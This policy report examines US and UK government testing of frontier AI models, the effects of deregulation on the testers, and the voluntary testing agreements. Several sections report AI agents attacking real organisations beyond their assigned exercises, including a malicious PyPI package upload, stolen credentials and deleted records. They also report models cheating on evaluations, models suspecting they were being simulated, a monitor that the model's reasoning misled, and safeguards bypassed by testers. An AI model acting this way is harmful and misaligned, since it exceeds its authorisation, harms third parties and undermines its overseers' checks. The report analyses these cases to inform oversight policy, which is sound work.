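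On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to compare ability alone. A customer of an American company would face those safeguards, so the gap in what an ordinary attacker could get from the models is narrower than the gap in scores.

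For policymakers, the most useful finding may be how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps, close to the 16 completed by Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. This fits UK AISI's estimate that recent open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before such abilities become available without the same safeguards. Officials can use the four-to-seven-month estimate as a rough deadline for fixing the software that hospitals and utilities depend on.

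### Unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations

Testers sometimes find behaviour they were not looking for. In late July 2026, AI agents in UK AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target relies on. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knew of no resulting harm. The institute's precautions had failed, however, and it has since changed the security of its tests.

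UK AISI then built a new evaluation based on recent cases of this kind and ran it on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's abilities and safety, gives the results. The institute gave Astra a hard hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world's responses, so Astra could not harm anyone. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

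In government simulations, UK AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had tested for a similar tendency by planting a forbidden but tempting target inside very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the target 55% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. From this and other tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra behaved better than Sol.

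This is the clearest public case of a government test contradicting a developer's favourable result. It suggests that good behaviour on one test may not carry over to a slightly different situation, and that explicit instructions can prevent most of the problem. What Astra would do outside a simulation is less clear, because it often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be simulated, and UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions. In a separate test, the institute did not find Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

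UK AISI also examined whether people could supervise Astra by reading its reasoning. It estimated that, without writing out any steps, Astra could solve about half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Supervisors have less reasoning to read when a model can solve problems this way. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in its own tests, so the institute's result was independent evidence of a known problem. The institute did not have time to complete its tests of whether Astra would escape monitoring while acting as an agent.

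### Benchmark scores and uplift

The British and American cyber tests come fairly close to measuring actual harm, because a model that takes over a simulated network has done most of what an attacker would do. Harm is more difficult to measure in chemistry and biology, where a correct answer is only one step towards a weapon.

Scale AI built the DualChem benchmark with CAISI, and the government chose chemistry as its subject. Experts wrote the questions, and doctoral-level reviewers checked them. According to FedScoop, earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests, while DualChem's questions are realistic and ambiguous in purpose. For example, a method for making a protein could be used for good or harm. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about four points, so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the best models' 67% and the typical 50% is too large for that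 error to explain.

A policymaker could conclude from DualChem that frontier models know a good deal of relevant chemistry. The models also usually answered questions they recognised as potentially dangerous, which is a reason to ask developers for better safeguards. But DualChem tests models working alone. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get. Measuring that requires a comparison with novices who have no model. A model that scores 67% would add little if novices with a search engine could answer 60% of the questions, but a great deal if they could answer only 15%.

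*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a test for dangerous capabilities should specify who the attacker is, what tools they already have and which obstacle the model removes.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks that took up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

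The models alone often did better than novices using them. A benchmark that tested only the models would therefore have overstated how much they helped these novices, although better-trained users might have benefited more. The advantage of having a model also depended on what other resources people had. According to Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift*, it was probably smaller on one virology task because the researchers supplied a key scientific paper.

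Even this study stopped well short of a weapon, because the participants worked entirely on computers and some of the hardest parts of biology are manual skills learned in a laboratory. Astra scored about 56% on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 22%, and as a precaution OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in biology. OpenAI also cautions in its system card that uplift studies in real laboratories might change that judgement. Such studies take weeks, so governments with a few days before a release must rely mostly on benchmarks.

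### Why held-out tests matter

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the public benchmark that the two institutes had used for Kimi K3. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because the flaws could have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different, older flaw and used it to take control. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark from flaws that became known after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, so exposure to the flaws in training did not explain all of its ability.

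Companies can therefore write fresh tests themselves. But a developer can't tune a model to a government's held-out test, choose its questions or drop it when the results are embarrassing. NIST has started to offer more of these tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose.

Models can still cheat when test questions are private. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, early versions of the model used a label left in the software to work out how many answers were correct. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers have to read the record of what a model did as well as its score, which takes skilled staff.

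Test scores also have a statistical limit, because accuracy on a fixed set of questions may differ from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. NIST distinguishes the two, as ExecutiveGov explains. Officials usually care about the wider population, since attackers won't ask exactly the 600 questions in DualChem.

### What each institute has contributed to system cards

Government testers can find weaknesses that developers have missed, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and both institutes did with Anthropic's filters. More recent public examples come mainly from Britain. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The institute's staff needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

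Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The later card for GPT-6 Astra is broadly consistent with this, with two sets of results from UK AISI and none from CAISI in its chapters on alignment, monitoring and dangerous capabilities. Two private organisations, SecureBio and Irregular, ran the outside tests of Astra's biological and cyber abilities.

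Secrecy could explain some of the difference, since an institute can test a model without appearing in its system card. CAISI can test models in classified settings, and a company could not publish what CAISI found there. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's restrictions took it offline, and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing assessments in June 2026.

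But secrecy explains missing details better than it explains missing credit. UK AISI also keeps much of its research private and works with intelligence agencies, yet companies name it. A company can acknowledge in a card that a government tested its model without giving the results, and in 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic described CAISI's findings in public. CAISI may have found less in these models, finished too late for the cards, or asked the companies not to name it. The cards are good evidence that Britain has contributed more to the public record on these models, but poor evidence about which institute found more in total.

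CAISI's publications leave the same uncertainty. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but published only about five assessments of named models. Two were joint reports with Britain in late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The others covered DeepSeek and Kimi models, which are Chinese. The assessments NIST has listed since May 2026 also cover Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM models. Most of the tests CAISI has published since 2024 therefore did not depend on its agreements with American developers.

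## The view that deregulation weakens security testing

Some critics think that repealing rules for AI developers weakens government testing of their models. Repeal doesn't remove a legal right to test, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI has ever had one. The critics' strongest argument is that testing depends on a few specialists whose skills are hard to replace, and on trust between them and particular people at the companies. Legal duties on developers and a stable mandate, they say, give the specialists money, leverage and a reason to work for the government. If a deregulating government takes these away, the specialists leave, and rebuilding the team takes much longer than losing it.

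Kevin Frazier (2025), a fellow at the University of Texas law school, made an early version of the argument in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*. He was responding in February 2025 to reports that the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. He predicted a "self-imposed, likely long-term brain drain" and compared the loss of 500 AI experts with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. The comparison exaggerates the loss because the 497 were not all AI experts, and Frazier himself wrote that they probably included people working on semiconductor subsidies.

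Two days earlier, in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group, had warned that the dismissals would deprive the country of "the eyes and ears we need" to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued that releasing untrustworthy models without adequate review would also scare customers away.

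Frazier and Green-Lowe objected to planned dismissals, and neither argued that repealing Biden's rules would itself drive testers out. Frazier came closest when he found cuts at the AI Safety Institute less surprising than those elsewhere in NIST, because the Biden administration had created the institute to serve its own approach to AI risk. An office that people associate with one president's regulatory programme is easy for the next president to cut. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, makes the broader claim in its title and calls for the government to rebuild its expertise.

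### Skills, trust and a mandate

Testers learn much of their skill by practice and can't easily write it down. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that elicitation takes a lot of experimentation, and that testers must then read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, used brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. An experienced tester knows what to try next when a model does suspiciously badly.

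Few people have this experience, and most of them work for developers. The Center for a New American Security (2025) says technical expertise is concentrated in "a handful of companies" and the government is "playing catch-up". The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs to pay its technical staff about $195,000 a year, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and to pay its senior researchers more than that scale allows.

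The relationships are also personal. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic told government testers where their defences were weak, in weekly meetings and daily exchanges. An engineer who has seen a tester handle one such secret carefully will be quicker to share the next. If that tester leaves, the memorandum of understanding still applies, but the successor has to earn the engineer's trust.

Legal duties on AI companies could support government testing. An office that has to read companies' reports can show Congress why it needs staff. A company that must already report its own test results gives up less by letting officials run their own tests. A specialist who could earn far more in industry may accept a government salary for the chance to influence how a powerful technology develops, but that chance looks smaller if no rule depends on the test results.

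It also takes less time to lose staff than to replace them. Frazier recounts that Biden's government-wide hiring drive had added 250 AI practitioners by October 2024, while the new administration planned to dismiss almost twice as many people from NIST alone. A replacement may wait months for a security clearance and then needs time to learn the work. The models keep improving in the meantime, so AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* warns that every delay in building capacity makes the job more costly.

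### How deregulation could reduce testing capacity

Deregulation could lead officials to resign even if nobody dismisses them. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, offer a simple model of the decision. An official's satisfaction with the job is

u = λω − (1 − λ)(x − x̂)²

where ω is pay and benefits, x is the policy the official wants, and x̂ is the policy the agency carries out. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the official cares about pay compared with policy. The agency's policy is a compromise, x̂ = αx + (1 − α)xₐ, between the official's wishes and a line xₐ that the president might set. The official's influence is α.

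Substituting the second equation into the first gives a loss from disagreement of (1 − λ)(1 − α)²(x − xₐ)². A new president can therefore make the job worse by moving the agency's line away from the official's views, or by cutting the official out of decisions. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the loss grows to about 2.6 times what it was (0.64 ÷ 0.25), even if nobody's policy views change.

Under the model, testers might be unusually sensitive to deregulation. People who took a large pay cut to join the government probably have a low λ, so disagreement over policy matters more to them than to most officials. Repealing the rules that their results were meant to inform also reduces their influence. This is an inference from the model, since Bolton and colleagues did not study AI testers.

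Recruitment could suffer for similar reasons. Frazier expected the apparent lack of job security to make AI experts think twice about joining. Green-Lowe noted that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic AI risk had only recently left the private sector, so the people the government most needs usually have a better-paid alternative. Political suspicion of AI companies further limits who can be recruited. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House removed Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. A researcher at a leading laboratory could reasonably conclude that they might lose a job at CAISI because of the experience it needs. However, this deterrent comes from concerns about loyalty, which an administration that favoured strict regulation could also have.

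The loss of reporting duties would weaken testing more slowly. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends such duties partly because they let governments develop expertise in collecting, analysing and sharing sensitive information about frontier models. Reports can also give testers time to prepare. For example, an office that learns in March that a company is training a much larger model can prepare its biology questions before the model arrives in June. The American reporting duty lasted about a year at most, so it had little time to produce these benefits.

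Companies might also take a change in government priorities as permission to share less. In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told an international summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) reported. A company can respond without withdrawing from its agreement, by sending the model a week later, leaving out the version without safeguards, or answering technical questions more slowly. This effect is plausible but very hard to prove, because outsiders would not see these changes and testers might attribute them to other causes, such as a busy release schedule.

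### Evidence from the US civil service

Nobody has published a study of how deregulation affects AI testers, but researchers have studied whether American civil servants leave when a new president takes office. Bolton and colleagues used the records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to estimate each employee's chance of leaving in the first year of a presidency and in other years. They also tested whether employees of agencies whose missions experts considered liberal or conservative left more often under a president of the opposite leaning. Their estimates control for age, education, local unemployment, occupation and agency.

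The effect was clearest among the roughly 7,000 career managers in the Senior Executive Service. Their departure rate rose from 7.7% to 9.3% in a president's first year, or about 110 extra departures. In agencies at odds with the president, the rate was another half a percentage point higher on average, mostly because of departures in the first three years. The most exposed managers worked in such an agency, during a transition, on subjects that the president rarely mentioned. Over three years, about 25.9% of them left, compared with 19.8% of the least exposed.

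Below that level the effects were tiny. Professionals and middle managers in the top three grades of the ordinary pay scale (GS-13 to GS-15) were less likely to leave in a president's first year. The fall is 0.4 percentage points in the paper's text but 0.1 in its table. Bolton and colleagues suspect that some stayed hoping to be promoted when senior posts became vacant.

In a hypothetical office with 40 technical staff, an extra 1.6 percentage points would mean less than one more departure in a president's first year, even if all of them reacted as strongly as senior executives. But an average understates the damage if only one person knows how to do a particular job. Suppose four of the 40 each have a skill that nobody else in the office has. At the senior executives' normal departure rate, the office would already have about a 27% chance of losing at least one of the four within a year,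 and a transition would raise that only slightly, to about 32%.

People who stay may also work less well. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party affiliation of almost two million employees. The mix of parties among political appointees changed sharply with each change of president but barely changed among career civil servants, so many officials spend years working for a president from the other party.

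Spenkuch and colleagues measured the effect on performance using about 1.1 million contracts overseen by some 15,000 procurement officers between 2004 and 2019. They compared each officer's results under a president of the same party with that officer's results under other presidents, so that differences in ability between officers would not skew the comparison. Cost overruns averaged 18.6% of a contract's initial value, and they were about one percentage point higher, or 6% in relative terms, when the officer and the president were from different parties. Among contracts worth at least $25,000, the difference was 1.8 points, or about $18,000 on a $1 million contract. For smaller contracts, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

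The effect was similar in the handovers from Bush to Obama and from Obama to Trump. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that mismatched officers got harder contracts or worse promotion prospects, and they think lower morale is the more likely cause. In a large survey, federal employees reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission when their party held the White House. The survey did not record party, so the researchers estimated it from each person's department, sex and minority status.

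This finding applies to testing better than the one on departures does, because complex contracts and elicitation both depend on effort that a supervisor can't easily see. The consequences could be worse in testing, because cost overruns caused by a procurement officer who loses interest show up in the accounts, while a tester who tries fewer prompts may just report that the model is safe. However, party affiliation is only a rough guide to whether testers share their office's aims. A Republican who joined to study catastrophic risks might be less happy with a "pro-innovation" mandate than a Democrat who joined to study Chinese models.

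Both studies leave out the Defense Department, and Bolton and colleagues also leave out classified roles and sensitive agencies, so the studies provide little evidence about the cleared specialists who help with nuclear testing. They also cover ordinary transitions, unlike the one in 2025. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 348,219 people left federal employment that year, 80.8% more than in 2024, while new hires fell by 55.6%.

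The US government lost 14% of its employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, according to an analysis by the journal *Science* reported in The Daily Beast's *US Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*. At 14 research-heavy agencies, eleven left for every one who joined. At those rates, the imaginary office of 40 would lose five or six people in a year and probably replace none of them.

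The policy analyst Dean Ball noted in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, that virtually everyone at the institute was a probationary employee. Such workers lack full civil service protection, which made them especially vulnerable to dismissal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that probationary employees left at a higher rate than the federal workforce as a whole in 2025, as Bogardus (2026) reported in *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit*. The share of federal workers with less than two years' experience fell from 16.2% to 10.3%, according to the Pew Research Center, though fewer new hires would explain part of that fall.

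*Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) examines how the 2025 changes affected federal employees' attitudes to their work. It uses a Gallup panel to compare them with similar state and local government workers, whom the changes did not affect. By the second quarter of 2025, job satisfaction among federal workers had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, and engagement by 0.17. The share looking for another job rose by about eight percentage points but soon returned to normal. Democrats and independents reacted much more strongly than Republicans but were no more likely to leave.

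That last result counts against the claim that disagreement over policy drives experts out. If it did, more of the unhappier group should have left. The result fits better with the morale effect that Spenkuch and colleagues found, in which dissatisfied officials stay and do less. However, Fenizia and Makridis could follow people only until early 2026, and their result may not apply to AI testers, who are more likely than most federal workers to be offered a large raise by an AI company.

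### Objections to each premise

A government can use scarce skills without employing the people who have them. Scale AI's work with CAISI on DualChem, which FedScoop reported, produced results 21 months after Trump revoked Biden's order. Private firms also ran the outside biology and cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra. A tester who leaves CAISI for one of these firms may still test the same models. Relying on contractors works less well when tests involve nuclear secrets. The government also needs at least a few experts of its own to tell good contractors from bad ones.

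Trust may also depend less on individuals than the argument implies. Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of working closely with CAISI in September 2025, nearly eight months after the revocation and three months after the centre's name and remit changed. Companies want to find dangerous flaws before attackers do, and they gain credibility from a government test. OpenAI has since urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is good evidence that the relationships survived deregulation, but weaker evidence that they could survive the loss of the people involved, since some of the staff on both sides may have stayed the same throughout.

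Britain is the best counterexample to the claim that testers need legal duties behind them. UK AISI has no such duties behind it, yet ABC News puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's. In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a list of tasks without restoring the reporting duty, and the administration has asked Congress to increase the centre's funding for 2027. Ball, too, wanted the federal government to have a "robust capacity" to test for catastrophic misuse. A government can therefore give testers a mandate because it wants the information, even if it doesn't want to regulate. A legal duty is also not necessarily stable. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* uses the Biden order as an example of how brittle rules become when they depend on a cooperative president.

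The weakest part of the argument is the claim that deregulation leads to lost staff. The cuts of 2025 were part of a drive to shrink the whole government, and Government Executive (2026) reported that the federal workforce fell by 12.3% between September 2024 and February 2026. Repealing rules for industry can't explain the losses at the National Institutes of Health, which mainly does and funds medical research but lost more than 1,100 scientists with doctorates in 2025, compared with 421 the year before.

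Most of the departures were voluntary, but that also does little to support this view. Futurism reports that only 16% of the 519 scientists with doctorates who left the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did so under the administration's orders. But the administration had offered federal workers paid leave until 30 September 2025 if they resigned, and Fenizia and Makridis date the rise in departures to that month. Many of those who quit were probably accepting that offer. The hiring freeze was also a decision about the size of government. It began with an exemption for national security roles, and AIP describes it as continuing indefinitely. The administration could have deregulated while keeping its testers and hiring more.

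Finally, rebuilding may not take as long as the critics fear. The United States announced new testing agreements with three companies less than 16 months after the revocation, after Mythos Preview had made the danger obvious. Bolton and colleagues also found that officials were less likely to leave agencies whose work the president talked about, so a cyber scare could help a testing office keep its staff. The office is small enough that a few dozen good hires would transform it. But training a tester takes much longer than signing an agreement, and a government that waits for a scare before hiring will be short of testers when it most needs them.

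## The view that security testing needs no regulation

The Trump administration has acted on the belief that a government can cut the rules for AI developers and still test their models for security risks. Supporters of this approach think companies will share more with a tester that can't punish them. They also expect that a narrow focus on security will win over people who distrust "AI safety", and that voluntary arrangements will keep up with the technology better than a statute could.

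The idea that a tester should not be a regulator predates the second Trump administration. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute under President Biden, defended it in an interview for CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She argued that the institute was "not a regulatory organization" because it had to be "nimble" when frontier models were so new and changed so fast. She thought companies were eager to cooperate, since an accident could hold back the whole industry. But Kelly's institute worked alongside the reporting duty in Biden's order, which the Trump administration removed while keeping the institute.

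### The change of remit in June 2025

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI on 3 June 2025, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, he told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

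Lutnick's list omits several subjects that Kelly had described a year earlier. Her institute planned guidance on synthetic content, such as faked images and recordings, and research into why models produce the outputs they do. It also wanted to coordinate AI safety work with allied governments. Lutnick instead told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and to promote American dominance of international standards. The move away from "safety" had begun before June. NIST had already removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's partners, according to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025).

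The main additions to CAISI's remit concern foreign models. CAISI had to compare American and adversary systems, track how widely people use foreign AI, and assess the state of international competition. It also had to look for foreign influence and backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider control or corrupt a system. Its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi come from these additions.

Much of the testing carried over. Kelly had already named cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as risks to test for, and her agreements with companies were voluntary too. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours safeguards on AI, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. The commentator Paulo Carvao (2025) was more critical. He found Lutnick's language "somewhat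 contradictory" because it promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to free innovators from them. A month later he described the change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Both readings are fair, since CAISI kept most of the tests but lost some of the research that might have helped it decide what to test next.

### The AI Action Plan's tasks for CAISI

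Seven weeks later, in July 2025, the White House (2025) brought back some of that research in its AI Action Plan. The plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, by the count in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The most important was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that understand weapons and hacking. The White House reasoned that American models are ahead, so the dangers in them are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. By this reasoning, an official can want to test American models without distrusting the companies that make them.

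Other tasks included helping federal agencies run their own evaluations, sharing information about threats to AI systems, setting security standards for data centres, and recruiting leading researchers. CAISI was also to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, according to the copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a policy database. This test fits the idea of a demonstrable security risk only loosely, since a model can repeat propaganda without helping anyone carry out an attack.

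The White House also gave CAISI a role in research on interpretability and AI control. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes these as understanding how AI systems work and ensuring that they remain under human control. Researchers had long worked on both under the name "AI safety".

The same plan told the White House budget office to help agencies find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The administration therefore set out to deregulate and test at the same time, and it later asked for money for the testing. Its 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's overall budget, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Congress may not grant the request, but an administration that saw testing as a leftover of Biden's regulation would be unlikely to make it.

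### Whether companies tell more to a tester without powers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company discovers a way past its own filters, and a tester's help in fixing it would be worth $1 million. If the tester has no regulatory powers, the company gains by reporting the flaw. If the tester can also fine the company $5 million for the flaw, reporting it costs the company a net $4 million. Even if the fine for hiding a flaw is $20 million, the company does better to hide it if it thinks the chance of being caught is below 20%.

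That chance is probably low in frontier AI, because the developers know far more about their models than any official does. So the argument has force, and it fits the weekly meetings and detailed reports that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025. But it supports separating the tester from the regulator, not abolishing the regulator. In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power over them. The Federal Aviation Administration still regulates pilots, but it usually waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation.

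CAISI is also less separate from the government's powers than its remit suggests. According to Lutnick's statement, it collaborates with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. A company that shows CAISI a dangerous ability is therefore revealing it to an office whose chief can restrict the model. Developers might reasonably prefer a regulator with published rules to a tester whose superiors can act without published rules.

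CAISI's evaluations could also "form the impetus for eventual regulations", according to the law firm Steptoe. The Action Plan itself encourages regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

### Support for a narrower remit

Limiting CAISI's remit to security has won it some support. The U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of the Republican senator Ted Budd, describes CAISI's experts as a "trusted resource" for leading American developers and praises its public work on Chinese models. Groups that worry about extreme risks were also pleased. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the emphasis on national security evaluations, and Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, listed the section on testing first among the parts to be excited about.

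It is harder to show that narrowing the office's remit produced the support for it. In 2024, when the office still had "safety" in its name, the Republican-led House Science Committee passed a bill to authorise a similar centre. Lutnick praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing, months before he changed the remit, according to Fortune (2025). The alarm over Mythos Preview in April 2026 would also have won support for almost any office that could test a model's hacking ability. The new remit probably mattered most inside the administration, where an office known for "AI safety" would have been an easy target.

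Supporters in Congress could not protect CAISI from the White House either. The letter from Budd's office cites a news report that the White House was reining in the unit, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing assessments that same month.

### Speed

Voluntary arrangements can change quickly. CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new remit without waiting for Congress, and NIST says it drafted the current ones to be flexible enough to respond to advances in AI. President Trump ordered tests of models' hacking abilities in June 2026, and Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that his administration had settled the details by 3 August. Congress has been much slower. The House Science Committee was working on another draft two years after it passed its bill.

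Part of this speed came from skipping steps that make rules dependable. The White House official who announced the tests did not immediately explain how the government would report the results or which measures it would use, and the framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News. Without it, companies can't prepare for the tests and outsiders can't judge whether they are any good. A statute also wouldn't have to slow down changes to the tests' content, where speed matters most. Congress could require developers to give access and leave the content to CAISI, which could then change it every month.

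### The 2026 incidents in which models attacked real companies

The hacking tests came days after two developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and that one of its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January.

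Anthropic (2026) later published a full assessment. All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that the same outside partner had built, with fictional targets. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In the January case, an early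 version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After investigating further, it concluded that the models had misread or disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet, and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. It reran the Mythos 5 case from various points, editing the evidence to look more real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened and no goal beyond the exercise.

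These incidents make it hard to separate security from the rest of AI safety. The harm was a cyberattack, which is within CAISI's remit, but the cause was the model's judgement about what it was allowed to do, a central subject of AI safety research. A test of hacking ability would measure whether a model can break into a company, but not whether it will do so unasked. Such a test would not show officials the difference found in a simulated copy of the exercise, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

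Limiting testing to "demonstrable" risks is also a problem. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. An office that waits until a risk is demonstrable will start testing for it after it has caused damage.

Defenders of the narrow remit can answer that better security would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it found that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three it studied in depth. This reply is weaker for agents whose jobs require internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that in the incident at UK AISI, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access, and the model still took unauthorised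 actions. Security tools can also fail for the same reason as the model. One of Anthropic's new monitors missed the PyPI attack because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

A better reply is that CAISI's remit already allows it to test for recklessness without any new law. The list of demonstrable risks begins with "such as", so CAISI may add to it, and the Action Plan includes research on AI control. CAISI staff at NIST also write about how agents cheat in evaluations. The incidents are therefore a strong argument against testing only what models can do, but a weaker one for regulating developers.

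Anthropic's handling of the incidents offers evidence both for and against relying on voluntary disclosure. The company searched its own records, published embarrassing results, and gave METR, the independent evaluation group, wide access to its transcripts and staff, which is how companies should behave if the case for voluntary testing is right. But its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident, its first explanation was too generous to its models, and METR's access depends on an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. A less careful company could have stopped after the first search or not searched at all.

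### Whether a plan that only recommends can sustain an office

The Action Plan lists all of CAISI's tasks under "Recommended Policy Actions". The Institute for Progress calls the plan a "should" and not a "shall" because it does not legally bind the agencies it names. Bullock wrote on the day the plan came out that its value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did.

The record since then is mixed. CAISI has signed new agreements, tested more models and kept nearly the same written remit despite another change of name. But the Institute for Progress estimated that doing all of CAISI's tasks properly would cost more than five times its funding at the time. Even the 2027 request comes close only to the institute's estimate for a minimal version, which would leave many tasks undone. Because the tasks are recommendations, CAISI can neglect some without breaking any law, and a president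 can withdraw them all without asking Congress.

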